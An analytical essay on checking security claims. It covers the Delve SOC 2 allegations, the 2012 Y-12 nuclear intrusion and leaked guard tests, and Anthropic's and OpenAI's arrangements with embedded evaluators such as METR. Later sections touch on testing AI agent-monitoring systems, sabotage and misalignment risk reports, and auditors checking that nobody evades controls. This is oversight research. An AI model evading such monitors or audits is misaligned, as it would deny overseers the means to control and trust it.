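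The identical wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because accountants use templates and a mistake in one will appear in every report made from it. Conclusions written before the tests would be far more serious, although a draft might contain standard text that the accountant was meant to change later. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports would help show whether that happened. Genuine tests at hundreds of companies should have found exceptions, so a set of final reports with almost none would be hard to explain. WeMoral reports that Delve offered in days what normally takes six to twelve months. An accountant might assess the design of a few controls in days, but could test how they operated over several months that quickly only if the customer had already kept good records.

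Delve's chief executive replied that the source was a hacker and not a whistleblower, according to WeMoral. That reply disputes how DeepDelver got the documents but doesn't answer the charge that nobody ran the tests. The start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, and a class action followed. Neither event proves the allegations, since an investor may leave to protect its reputation and anyone can file a suit. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* found the claims specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them. They remain unproven, and no insider at Delve has publicly confirmed them.

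The case matters to people who rely on certificates even if Delve is eventually cleared, because customers had no easy way to tell a real report from a fabricated one. IANS warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that if the certificates were flawed, the companies that relied on them might bear the legal consequences. Chio (2026) argues in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that a report can differ widely from what happens inside a company, though he runs a business in the same field and may benefit from that conclusion.

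A large AI developer can afford an established accounting firm and would risk a great deal by using a fake report, so its report is more likely to be narrow in scope than fabricated. A reviewer can check for fabrication fairly easily by asking the accounting firm to confirm that it issued the report. To check that the firm actually did the tests, the reviewer would need to see its working papers and repeat some of the tests.

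## The Y-12 nuclear site: self-assessment and inspection

Accountants test a control mainly by checking records of its use. Inspectors at US nuclear weapons sites can also stage an attack to see whether the guards stop it. The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium. It had held such exercises for years and planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year. In July 2012, three peace activists cut through its fences and reached the outer wall of the uranium store. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the site and hires contractors to run and guard it. DOE had thought security there was unusually good, mostly because the contractors had said so.

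### The night of the intrusion

The activists, whom Oak Ridge Today (2012) named as Greg Boertje-Obed, Megan Rice and Michael Walli, arrived in the early hours of July 28. They set off several alarms, which the guards knew about at once. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reconstructs what happened next.

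An officer inside the building checked the area with a camera that could swivel and zoom. The rules did not allow this, because an intruder can watch a moving camera and avoid its view. The camera showed the activists, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. When the activists hammered on the wall, guards mistook them for maintenance workers, who the guards said often came at night without warning. The first officer to drive to the scene answered a phone call in his car. He told investigators he noticed the activists only when they walked up and surrendered.

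A fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been broken for about six months. Y-12 rated its cameras "security significant" rather than "critical", so repairs could wait. Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, rated its cameras critical, and the department required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours. Another security feature, which the Inspector General did not identify, would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the security zone. It wasn't working either, and nobody knew how long it had been down, because staff who tested the equipment checked only that it was sending a signal.

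### Good ratings from the contractors' own reports

Y-12's physical security had looked good on paper since at least 2010. The contractors assessed themselves, and the local office of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, used their assessments to write quarterly reports for headquarters. Headquarters relied on those reports to give the contractors high ratings. An official who checked the file would have found favourable self-assessments, quarterly reports and ratings, all based on what the contractors had said about themselves.

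Local officials knew more than the reports showed. Contractor and federal staff received a daily list of faulty equipment. Repairs were falling further behind, partly because the site had reassigned maintenance workers to install a new alarm system. But nobody worked out whether the faults together left part of the site exposed.

NNSA had even certified the contractor's "assurance system", the measures and self-inspections it used to monitor its own performance. According to *Nuclear Security* (2014), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, this system did not track false-alarm rates or the maintenance of security equipment until after the intrusion. Both were among the causes. Twitter had been able to choose the framework for its own assessment, and Y-12's contractor had a similar advantage because it could do well on its own measures while they missed the worst problems.

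DOE's inspection office had made one check of its own, in May 2012, and concluded that Y-12 was highly likely to detect intruders. The alarms did go off in July, so the conclusion was right in a narrow sense. But the inspectors had examined only the alarm system, and the failures were mostly in what happened after an alarm.

### Why federal officials deferred to the contractors

NNSA's yearly budget for physical security doubled from about $360 million in 2001 to $728 million in 2008, and officials complained that detailed rules and constant inspections were slowing the sites' work. In response, DOE and NNSA moved from 2009 to a style of oversight known as "hands-off, eyes-on". The inspection office scaled back its full inspections between 2010 and 2012. It also made more suggestions and issued far fewer of the formal findings that require a site to plan repairs. Some local NNSA offices stopped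 their annual security surveys and instead watched the contractors inspect themselves.

Officials told GAO that these changes meant they wasted less time on duplicate inspections and could concentrate on the riskiest activities. But NNSA had little data to show what it had gained, and at Y-12 the new approach left federal staff unsure what they were allowed to do. They told the Inspector General that once the contractor had identified a fault and arranged a substitute, such as a guard to check an area that a camera should have covered, they could not make it carry out the repair. One official said he had been told not to evaluate how the contractors did their work. Another said the substitutes could become permanent.

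In March 2012, four months before the intrusion, NNSA staff at Y-12 watched the contractor inspect one of its own facilities. They judged that its method of testing motion sensors was too weak and broke the department's rules. The contractor had used its new freedom to exempt itself from those rules. Other NNSA officials at the site then decided the problem was not a security vulnerability. This episode did not cause the July breach, but it shows that observing the contractor's inspections was of limited use when the observers could not require it to fix the faults they found.

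DOE's inspection office later concluded that weak oversight and assurance systems had "essentially blinded NNSA senior management", according to *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014), ExchangeMonitor's trade-press account of the office's heavily redacted report. That may be fair to headquarters, but it is too kind to the officials at Y-12, who received the list of broken equipment every day.

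### How a mock attack works

Live exercises at Y-12 cost $50,000 to $85,000 each in the early 2000s, so planners ran most attacks as computer simulations and staged only a few live. In a live exercise, a team playing terrorists tries to reach a target and the site's guards try to stop it. Both sides carry laser equipment that registers hits, and anyone who takes a fatal hit drops out. The guards may know the general method, because the Department of Energy's *Protective Force Inspectors Guide* (2005) was available to the sites as well as to inspectors. But the guards are not supposed to know which building the attackers will choose or how they will approach it.

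Planners could also ask a real employee to act as if the attackers had recruited him, and to help them in any way his badge and duties allow, such as describing the guards' routine, leaving a door open or switching off a sensor. The exercise would then test whether colleagues notice, and whether one person can disable a sensor alone. AI developers could adopt this part of the method most directly. An assessor with an ordinary engineer's account could try to copy a decoy file that the company protects the same way as its model weights.

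### Guards who knew what was coming

On June 26, 2003, Y-12 staged four mock attacks. Simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them, but the guards won all four. The site's federal manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed that two members of the guard force who took part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. They denied that this had affected their actions. Investigators watched the same simulations and found that a guard who had seen them could have recognized from certain events which attack was under way. The Inspector General concluded that the test results were unreliable.

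Y-12's guards might have won all four attacks because they were good or because they knew the plans, so the result was very weak evidence of their skill. The manager had reason to doubt it only because he could compare it with a prediction from simulations. If the simulations had favoured the guards, he would probably have accepted four wins as confirmation.

The investigators also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had been leaking test plans since the mid-1980s, including which building and even which wall the attackers would target. Some described parking trucks to use as cover, or replacing weaker guards with better ones, before an exercise. Others said that guards had taken the batteries out of their laser equipment, or smeared mud or Vaseline on the sensors, so that the guards would not register as killed.

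These older claims are less certain than the 2003 leak. The Inspector General found the witnesses credible but had no documents to support or refute their accounts, and two employees of Wackenhut, the guard contractor, denied leaking anything. They pointed out that guards trained hardest at the most vulnerable buildings, which were also the most likely targets in a test, so a colleague might mistake ordinary training for a leak. That is a reasonable explanation for some of the testimony, but it doesn't account for the mud and Vaseline. One of the two also acknowledged that guards had tampered with the equipment years earlier, although he said managers had dealt with it.

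Wackenhut helped plan the exercises that tested its own guards, and the government considered the results when judging the site's defences. The Inspector General recommended that officials reconsider this arrangement. Nine years later, another test leaked in much the same way.

After the 2012 intrusion, DOE's inspection office conducted a full inspection of Y-12, which included a written test of the guards' knowledge. At about 11 pm on August 29, an inspector found a copy of the next day's test in the patrol car of the guard escorting him. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), the inspection office had emailed the test to the site's operating contractor so that somebody could check the questions. The contractor forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, and within a day or so supervisors were passing it to their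 subordinates, with the answers, as a training aid.

The guard company's staff all denied that they had intended to cheat. The Inspector General had no direct evidence against them but doubted their account, partly because the document's heading identified it as a test. One officer had also warned in an email that it would not be good for guards to have the questions "in hand during an audit". The inspectors had needed the contractor's help because federal security officials often lacked the detailed knowledge to check such a test. An inspector who depends on a company to explain its systems may have to reveal what he plans to examine, and AI regulators with few technical staff would face the same problem.

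### What changed at Y-12

DOE acted quickly at first. Y-12 halted operations for two weeks, reclassified its cameras as critical within a day and repaired most of the important equipment. One repaired camera failed again within days. NNSA put the guards under the site's operating contractor, so one company was responsible for both the cameras and the people who responded to them. Oak Ridge Today reported that the guard company lost its Y-12 contract after the test leaked. DOE's inspectors also reviewed other sites holding the same class of nuclear material and found their security adequate.

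The changes in oversight were less stable. NNSA's headquarters began regular security inspections in 2013, but the programme ended after a new acting head of the agency decided that inspecting should not be the security office's main job. Two reorganisations left headquarters with roughly the same structure as before the breach. In 2014 GAO criticised NNSA for making these changes without the long-term plan that NNSA's own task force had called for as a priority. NNSA promised to finish one by the end of that year. A separate plan for the sites' security equipment, which Congress had required, was still unfinished in February 2016, according to Schneidmiller's *NNSA Still Hasn’t Finished Physical Security Plan* (2016).

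The new alarm system project cost more than $50 million, finished on time and met all its formal requirements. But *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), an audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General, found that false and nuisance alarms made up more than 35% of the alarms operators handled between May 2012 and July 2014. That figure is an average over a period that began before the intrusion, so it can't show whether the rate was falling. But the cause remained, because the site had saved money by connecting a more sensitive system to old sensors and wiring. A review estimated that completing the work properly would cost about $300 million.

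The auditors also found that before the system went live, staff had listed almost 200 faults in its maps, 36 of them critical to how the system worked. Managers put off the repairs and asked security officials not to raise the faults at daily project meetings. Nearly half of the significant faults remained at the time of the audit.

### Conditions for an informative inspection

The Y-12 test plans leaked through people who had a legitimate reason to see them, so a surprise test requires keeping the plan from anyone being tested. Total surprise would be dangerous where guards carry loaded weapons, so somebody on site has to know that an attack is only an exercise. An AI developer's offices don't present that danger, so inspectors could arrive at short notice, as envisaged for the top AI Assurance Level, and name the system they want to test only once they are inside.

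Inspectors also need to choose what to test, including which people, because if managers can swap in their best guards, the test measures only those guards. After learning that extra guards had been standing by for exercises, Wackenhut introduced a "snapshot", which fixed everyone's position at a given moment and started the exercise from there. An inspector at an AI developer could similarly pick names from that day's list of people with access to the weights, before anyone had time to remove names they didn't want tested.

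Records alone would have made Y-12's guards look better trained than they were. In 2005 the DOE Office of Inspector General found that some guards at Oak Ridge had signed attendance sheets for training they never received. Only the guards could have told an auditor that the sheets were false. But interviews can also produce claims that no document supports, such as the stories about leaked exercises. An inspector therefore needs both records and interviews, and should talk to staff without their managers present.

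Inspection helps little if the inspector cannot make anyone act on the findings. The broken camera at Y-12 was already on a list, but the site needed someone with the authority to set a deadline for the repair and the money to pay for it. For an AI developer, that might mean someone who can suspend access to a model until the company closes a route by which one employee could copy it.

### Where the comparison stops

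The people who broke into Y-12 in 2012 were outsiders who, as far as the official reports show, had no badges or inside help, so the intrusion is poor evidence about how well the site controlled its own staff. In 2005 the Inspector General found a case closer to an insider breach, in which 16 foreign construction workers had used false documents to enter the site on multiple occasions. The main lesson of 2012 is about the contractors' reports on themselves, because an AI developer could make the same mistakes in reporting on its insider controls.

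Guarding a building also differs from guarding files. A thief has to carry uranium out past the guards, and afterwards some of it is missing. An employee who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and may do it from home. A computer network may also have many more routes out than a building. A developer that stops a mock theft therefore has good evidence about the route the tester tried, but much weaker evidence about the others.

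DOE also had far more authority over Y-12 than any government has over an AI developer. It owned the site, wrote the security rules and could dismiss the contractors. Even so, its local staff believed they could not order a camera repaired. A regulator of AI developers would need a law that gave it such powers, and staff who knew they were expected to use them.

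## Anthropic: published security claims and evaluators with staff-level access

Unlike DOE's inspectors at Y-12, outsiders mostly need an invitation to examine Anthropic's security. In October 2026 the company announced an unusually broad invitation to six employees of METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They work at Anthropic as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as staff. They could check much of what Anthropic has published about its insiders, but METR's published work there has so far dealt mainly with how AI models behave and how fast they are improving.

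### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's main safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, includes a security standard against the theft of model weights. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025 and reportedly narrowed the security standard that month to cover fewer kinds of insider. The claims in the two 2026 risk reports that Carlucci and colleagues summarised cover unsophisticated insiders but not sophisticated ones.

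How much Anthropic is promising depends on whether "sophisticated" refers to access or skill. An engineer who works every day on the servers that run a model might be able to copy it with very little skill. If Anthropic counts him as sophisticated because of his access, the claim leaves out the people best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic is promising much more if it means skill, because the claim then covers him.

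The 2026 version of the policy, v3.0, covers insiders more broadly. It requires security to protect against insider threats, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It also recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and it names SL4, the second-highest level on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. Ordinary controls against theft work poorly against a rogue chief executive, so Anthropic deserves some credit for naming the problem. But the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it wants all developers to be required to do, and the advice about chief executives is addressed to the industry. Mowshowitz finds it unclear how far Anthropic would try to follow its own advice if rivals ignored it.

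The policy also sets up veto points for big advances in capabilities, involving senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the directors. A board that can veto a plan protects against a rogue chief executive better than encryption does, as long as the board hears about the plan. But Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time, and Mowshowitz concludes that the whole design depends on trust.

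Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a related complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's work on legislation. Calvin says Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it deploys only internally. Employees can use those models before any customer can, so such a gap would matter more for insider risk than for most other risks.

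### Two failures involving contractors

The most informative evidence about Anthropic's insider controls comes from Anthropic. Its risk report of August 14, 2026 describes two failures, both involving contractors.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon were not running on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* explains that a setting intended for internal use had disabled both the filters and the log of their alerts. The gap covered a pool of about 50,000 contractors, whom outside suppliers had recruited and vetted. Anthropic admitted that many of these suppliers could not have screened out even an unskilled malicious applicant.

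Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the 133 million exchanges for dangerous biological content. It flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from exercises in which testers probed the model's limits, and 62 from elsewhere. Reviewers read the 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises. They found nothing clearly malicious, though a handful of conversations could have served a harmful purpose as well as a legitimate one.

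This search is reasonable for finding misuse by contractors but weaker for finding misuse by staff. Clubic mentions no manual review of the 757 exchanges from Anthropic's own teams. Those were probably routine tests, but a malicious employee's questions would be among them. The sample of 30 could also easily miss misuse. If 19 of the 378 exercises had been misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 19 about one time in five.

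In the second failure, contractors gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. In April 2026, workers at a data-labelling supplier exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. Their access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for two of those weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from someone outside the company and says it then closed the access within 90 minutes.

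Anthropic's 90-minute response time is good, but it is counted from when somebody told the company that contractors were using a restricted model for things outside their work. The several weeks before that are a better measure of its monitoring, which had apparently not noticed this use.

The key let the contractors use the model but did not give them a copy of its weights, so the episode doesn't contradict a claim about theft. It is harder to reconcile with a general claim to protect against unsophisticated insiders. Whoever found the flaw may have been skilled, but a security team would not expect a sophisticated attacker among data labellers.

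Anthropic concluded that similar, undiscovered problems were now more likely to exist, and it raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from very low to low but not negligible. Like a listed company's report of a material weakness, these admissions deserve more weight than the reassurances around them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought somewhat better of the company for volunteering so much, assuming it had not left out the worst. Only someone who can see what Anthropic did not publish can test that assumption.

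### From reading reports to working inside

Outside reviewers of Anthropic first worked from documents. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to sabotage anything important. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with the unredacted text and other material. Anthropic revised that report during the review, so METR assessed both versions and published an account of how its two reviews differed.

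In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on the automation of AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the sample size, the questions and the framing. In October, METR reviewed the section on misaligned models in Anthropic's next risk report, published in August. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methods but agreed that the risk was low.

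A reviewer working from documents can tell whether an argument is coherent but will find it much harder to tell whether its facts are true. A developer that wanted to deceive the reviewer could do so by choosing which documents to provide.

Anthropic also used a reviewer with far more access, its own model Claude Mythos 5. Clubic reports that the model took 24 minutes to check the August section on misalignment against much of the company's Slack, confidential documents and source code. It judged the section honest overall but found one passage too reassuring, because a mechanism for excluding data had failed several times. This kind of review can quickly find contradictions in a company's records, but it can't replace an independent check, because Anthropic trained the reviewer and the section was about whether such models can be trusted.

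Under the arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15, the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It has a contractual right to redact material from METR's reports, but only in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

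Accounts of the limits differ slightly. CNA says METR is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, while UA.News says Anthropic may remove these three things from a report. The difference matters because an evaluator can still base a conclusion on a document it has seen but can't quote.

Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic's scheme has two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report, which describes the missing filters. So the outside body closest to Anthropic's contractor problem has the weakest right to publish its findings.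 Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

These terms followed some negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing their trade secrets. One of its sources said that Anthropic had since become more open. On October 14, METR had set out what it wanted from developers, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

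### What redaction removed in November

METR's report of November 5, 2026 is the clearest example so far of what a redaction right allows. Between August 12 and October 29, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The project began before the October arrangement, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, called it separate from the embedded evaluators in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. The project also had broader redaction terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on anything removed, according to a German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

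METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

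The unredacted evidence was not a fair sample of what METR had seen. It included informal Slack polls in which employees put their own productivity gain at up to 12 times. METR considered those polls very weak evidence. An estimate from benchmark scores, which is better evidence, was also available. METR reported that it had seen no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, though it said it had changed its mind several times and was not confident. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible obstacles, so outsiders could not judge for themselves how confident to be.

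McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The second reason is serious and would justify removing training methods even if Anthropic had no competitors to worry about. It less clearly justifies removing so much, and only people who have seen the missing pages can judge whether it does.

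METR's conclusions were still useful. In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR compared the public version with a private one and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's right to redact did not stop METR from contradicting the company's public account, which is some evidence that METR's conclusions are its own. The evidence would be stronger if the finding had been plainly bad for Anthropic, but the company was about to sell shares to the public and may have had investors who liked the idea of rapid progress.

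Redactions of this kind could make a report on insider controls almost useless. Suppose METR wrote that few employees could copy the weights on their own, and Anthropic removed the number. "Few" might mean five or 200. A developer and an evaluator could avoid this by agreeing beforehand to publish these figures in bands, such as "fewer than 20", which would be informative to reviewers without helping a thief much.

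It also helps if the evaluator can state that nothing important is missing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report opens with METR's statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can weigh a report with such a statement differently from one with a long list of removals.

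### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's first trial of embedded evaluation had stricter terms. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, to test its system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Both had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

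METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose any redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. There is therefore outside evidence that the system had faults, but only OpenAI's word that it repaired them. To verify the repairs, someone would need to try the same attacks again.

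On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, each assessor will get access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what it is studying. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access.

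Under the terms described by Apollo, an AI safety organisation, six people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which the evaluators in the summer could not do.

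Another of Apollo's terms would be a serious problem in a study of insider controls. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless it can confirm it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule would protect OpenAI from gossip and mistakes. But if an engineer said that his manager told him to approve a request he thought improper, there might be no document to confirm it, and Apollo couldn't publish his account unless OpenAI attested to its own misconduct.

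### Insider claims that evaluators could check

METR's staff at Anthropic are well placed to test access to the model weights in the way accountants test access to a company's ledger. They could also check whether the setting that turned off the filters on the contractors' platforms exists elsewhere, and whether suppliers now screen applicants properly.

With permission, METR's evaluators could use their own accounts to stage a mock insider theft, like the one planners could stage at Y-12. Their access roughly matches that of one of Anthropic's teams, so trying to reach material that team has no reason to see would show how far an ordinary employee could get.

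Claims about leaders are harder to test because the evaluators are there with the leaders' consent. Evaluators could still look for cases where someone refused a request from a senior person, as an auditor testing for management override might. Legal privilege may also limit what they can see, because companies often put lawyers in charge of investigations into employees, which can make the results privileged. METR could therefore have access to most of Anthropic's systems and still be unable to read the file on its most serious insider incident.

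As far as the public record shows, evaluators haven't checked any of Anthropic's claims about who can reach its weights, how its suppliers vet contractors, or what would stop an executive. METR's list of its work up to early November includes reviews of Anthropic's claims about misaligned models and automated research, but none on those subjects. The closest evaluation was in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents, along with some security systems, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. An employee who used an agent to do something harmful might have to get past the same monitors, so this was a partial test of one insider control.

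METR can't yet be faulted for not having published work on insiders. Anthropic announced the six-person arrangement only in October, and METR mainly studies what AI systems can do. But a safety case can't cite embedded evaluators as evidence for an insider control they haven't examined. The assessments planned at OpenAI won't provide such evidence there either, since they concern training, alignment and the monitoring of models.

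### Six people, chosen by the company

Six people can be useful even though they cannot watch everyone at a company that had 50,000 contractors on its rating platforms alone. One METR employee found several vulnerabilities at Anthropic in three weeks, and two researchers did the same at OpenAI. Small teams seem quite capable of showing that a control is broken, but showing that it works takes much more effort because they have to try many routes and keep trying as the systems change. If the six reported finding no way to copy the weights, a reviewer would need to know how many days they had spent looking.

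The evaluators also have limited time to examine insider controls because METR wants to study other things. If Anthropic wants credit for these controls, it could pay for a separate team of security specialists with the same rights to publish. Regulators could also require such a team.

The objection that developers choose their own evaluators is stronger. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but banks don't pick their examiners or negotiate what the examiners may publish. An evaluator knows that a developer who dislikes its reports could probably find a more lenient evaluator when the agreement ends.

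METR depends less on the companies it assesses than an accounting firm does on its clients. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. In August it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could keep operating without Anthropic's goodwill. But it accepts free use of the companies' models, which can be worth a lot of money, and it needs their permission to do its most interesting work. METR says on its *About METR* page that, in its reports on companies, it discloses any conflicts of interest it can't remove.

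METR's record with Anthropic is somewhat reassuring. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, and Anthropic gave it more access in October, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if Anthropic only wanted approval. It is harder to generalise from this one relationship to other developers, who might choose evaluators less likely to criticise them. A regulator could solve most of this problem by choosing the evaluator itself or by limiting the developer's choice to an approved list.

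### Evaluators as insiders

An embedded evaluator can see things that a thief would want, so a developer that invites one in has one more insider to control. The Straits Times reports that companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and one careless or dishonest METR employee could in principle harm either company.

METR says in *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) that it requires phishing-resistant logins, limits most services to approved devices, and lets researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to use. It also has a SOC 2 certification, though only the weaker Type I.

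A month after METR published that description, one of its researchers put a tool for managing AI agents on a personal cloud server. AI had written much of the software, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key, and used the key for three weeks. METR's *Update on Security at METR* (2026) values the stolen usage at about $600,000, although the developer had provided it free. METR missed the theft partly because its own tests often produce huge volumes of traffic.

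METR's separation of sensitive from ordinary work limited the damage, because the researcher had no access to sensitive material and the key worked only for public models. That separation failed in a second incident. In May 2026, METR accidentally left a way to query a database of unpublished results through its public website. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but it contained some output from models that were non-public or otherwise restricted. Attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models were probing METR's systems at the time, and tried that part of the site in passing. METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw, which an independent researcher reported.

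METR is mostly vouching for itself when it says that nobody took sensitive data, though a security consultant confirmed its findings on the first incident. It was candid about both incidents, and has since hired a head of security, improved its monitoring and separated its public systems from its internal ones. Developers should still ask METR for the kind of evidence it asks of them, but neither incident is a good argument for keeping evaluators out. Anthropic's own contractors got hold of a restricted model that spring, and its rating pool had about 50,000 people, compared with six from METR.

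Having evaluators work on Anthropic's laptops removes much of the risk. A break-in at METR won't expose notes kept there, and Anthropic can log what the evaluators open, as it would for any employee. But Anthropic could also use those logs to see which employees METR had been talking to. An engineer with a complaint about an executive might not want to send it to a METR evaluator's Anthropic account. The private interviews METR has requested would help, as long as the conversations and notes stay off Anthropic's systems.

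## Laws and standards for auditing frontier AI developers

METR and Anthropic negotiated the terms of METR's access between themselves. Another developer could show an evaluator much less and still advertise an independent review. A common scale would let readers compare the two reviews, and a law could set a minimum for every developer. Researchers have proposed a scale. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws that bear on what developers claim about their insiders, though so far these laws do more to penalise false claims than to have them checked.

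### The four AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors with access to confidential information verify leading developers' claims about safety and security. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that would probably carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal. The paper's most useful contribution is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can give. The researchers describe their own cost estimates as very uncertain.

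| Level | Time | Rough cost | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks, sometimes a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | That the parts examined resemble the rest, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
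| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to evade the checks |

At AAL-1, an auditor tests one AI system, mostly through the API that customers use, and may switch off some safeguards. For everything else, she relies on the company's written statements, an organisation chart and interviews with a few key people. At AAL-2, she also reads safety cases, incident records and records of decisions, and interviews staff in several departments about what they do in practice. At AAL-3, she may examine any system or decision, and follows major decisions as the company makes them. At AAL-4, several independently chosen teams re-examine areas the others have covered, inspect buildings at short notice and rely on logs that reveal tampering.

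The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for anyone worried about self-attestation. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's account of itself, whereas an AAL-2 auditor uses that account as a guide and bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she gathers. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. The two higher levels were not yet feasible, but might become so during 2027 with heavy investment in the tools.

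An audit's level doesn't show which risks the auditor examined. The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security and wider social harms, but an audit may examine only one of them. A thorough AAL-2 audit of a model's safeguards against biological misuse, for example, would provide no evidence about who can steal the model.

### One claim at each level

If a developer claims that no single employee can copy its model weights, an auditor could disprove the claim by finding one engineer who can, but confirming it would require checking every employee and every way the weights could be copied.

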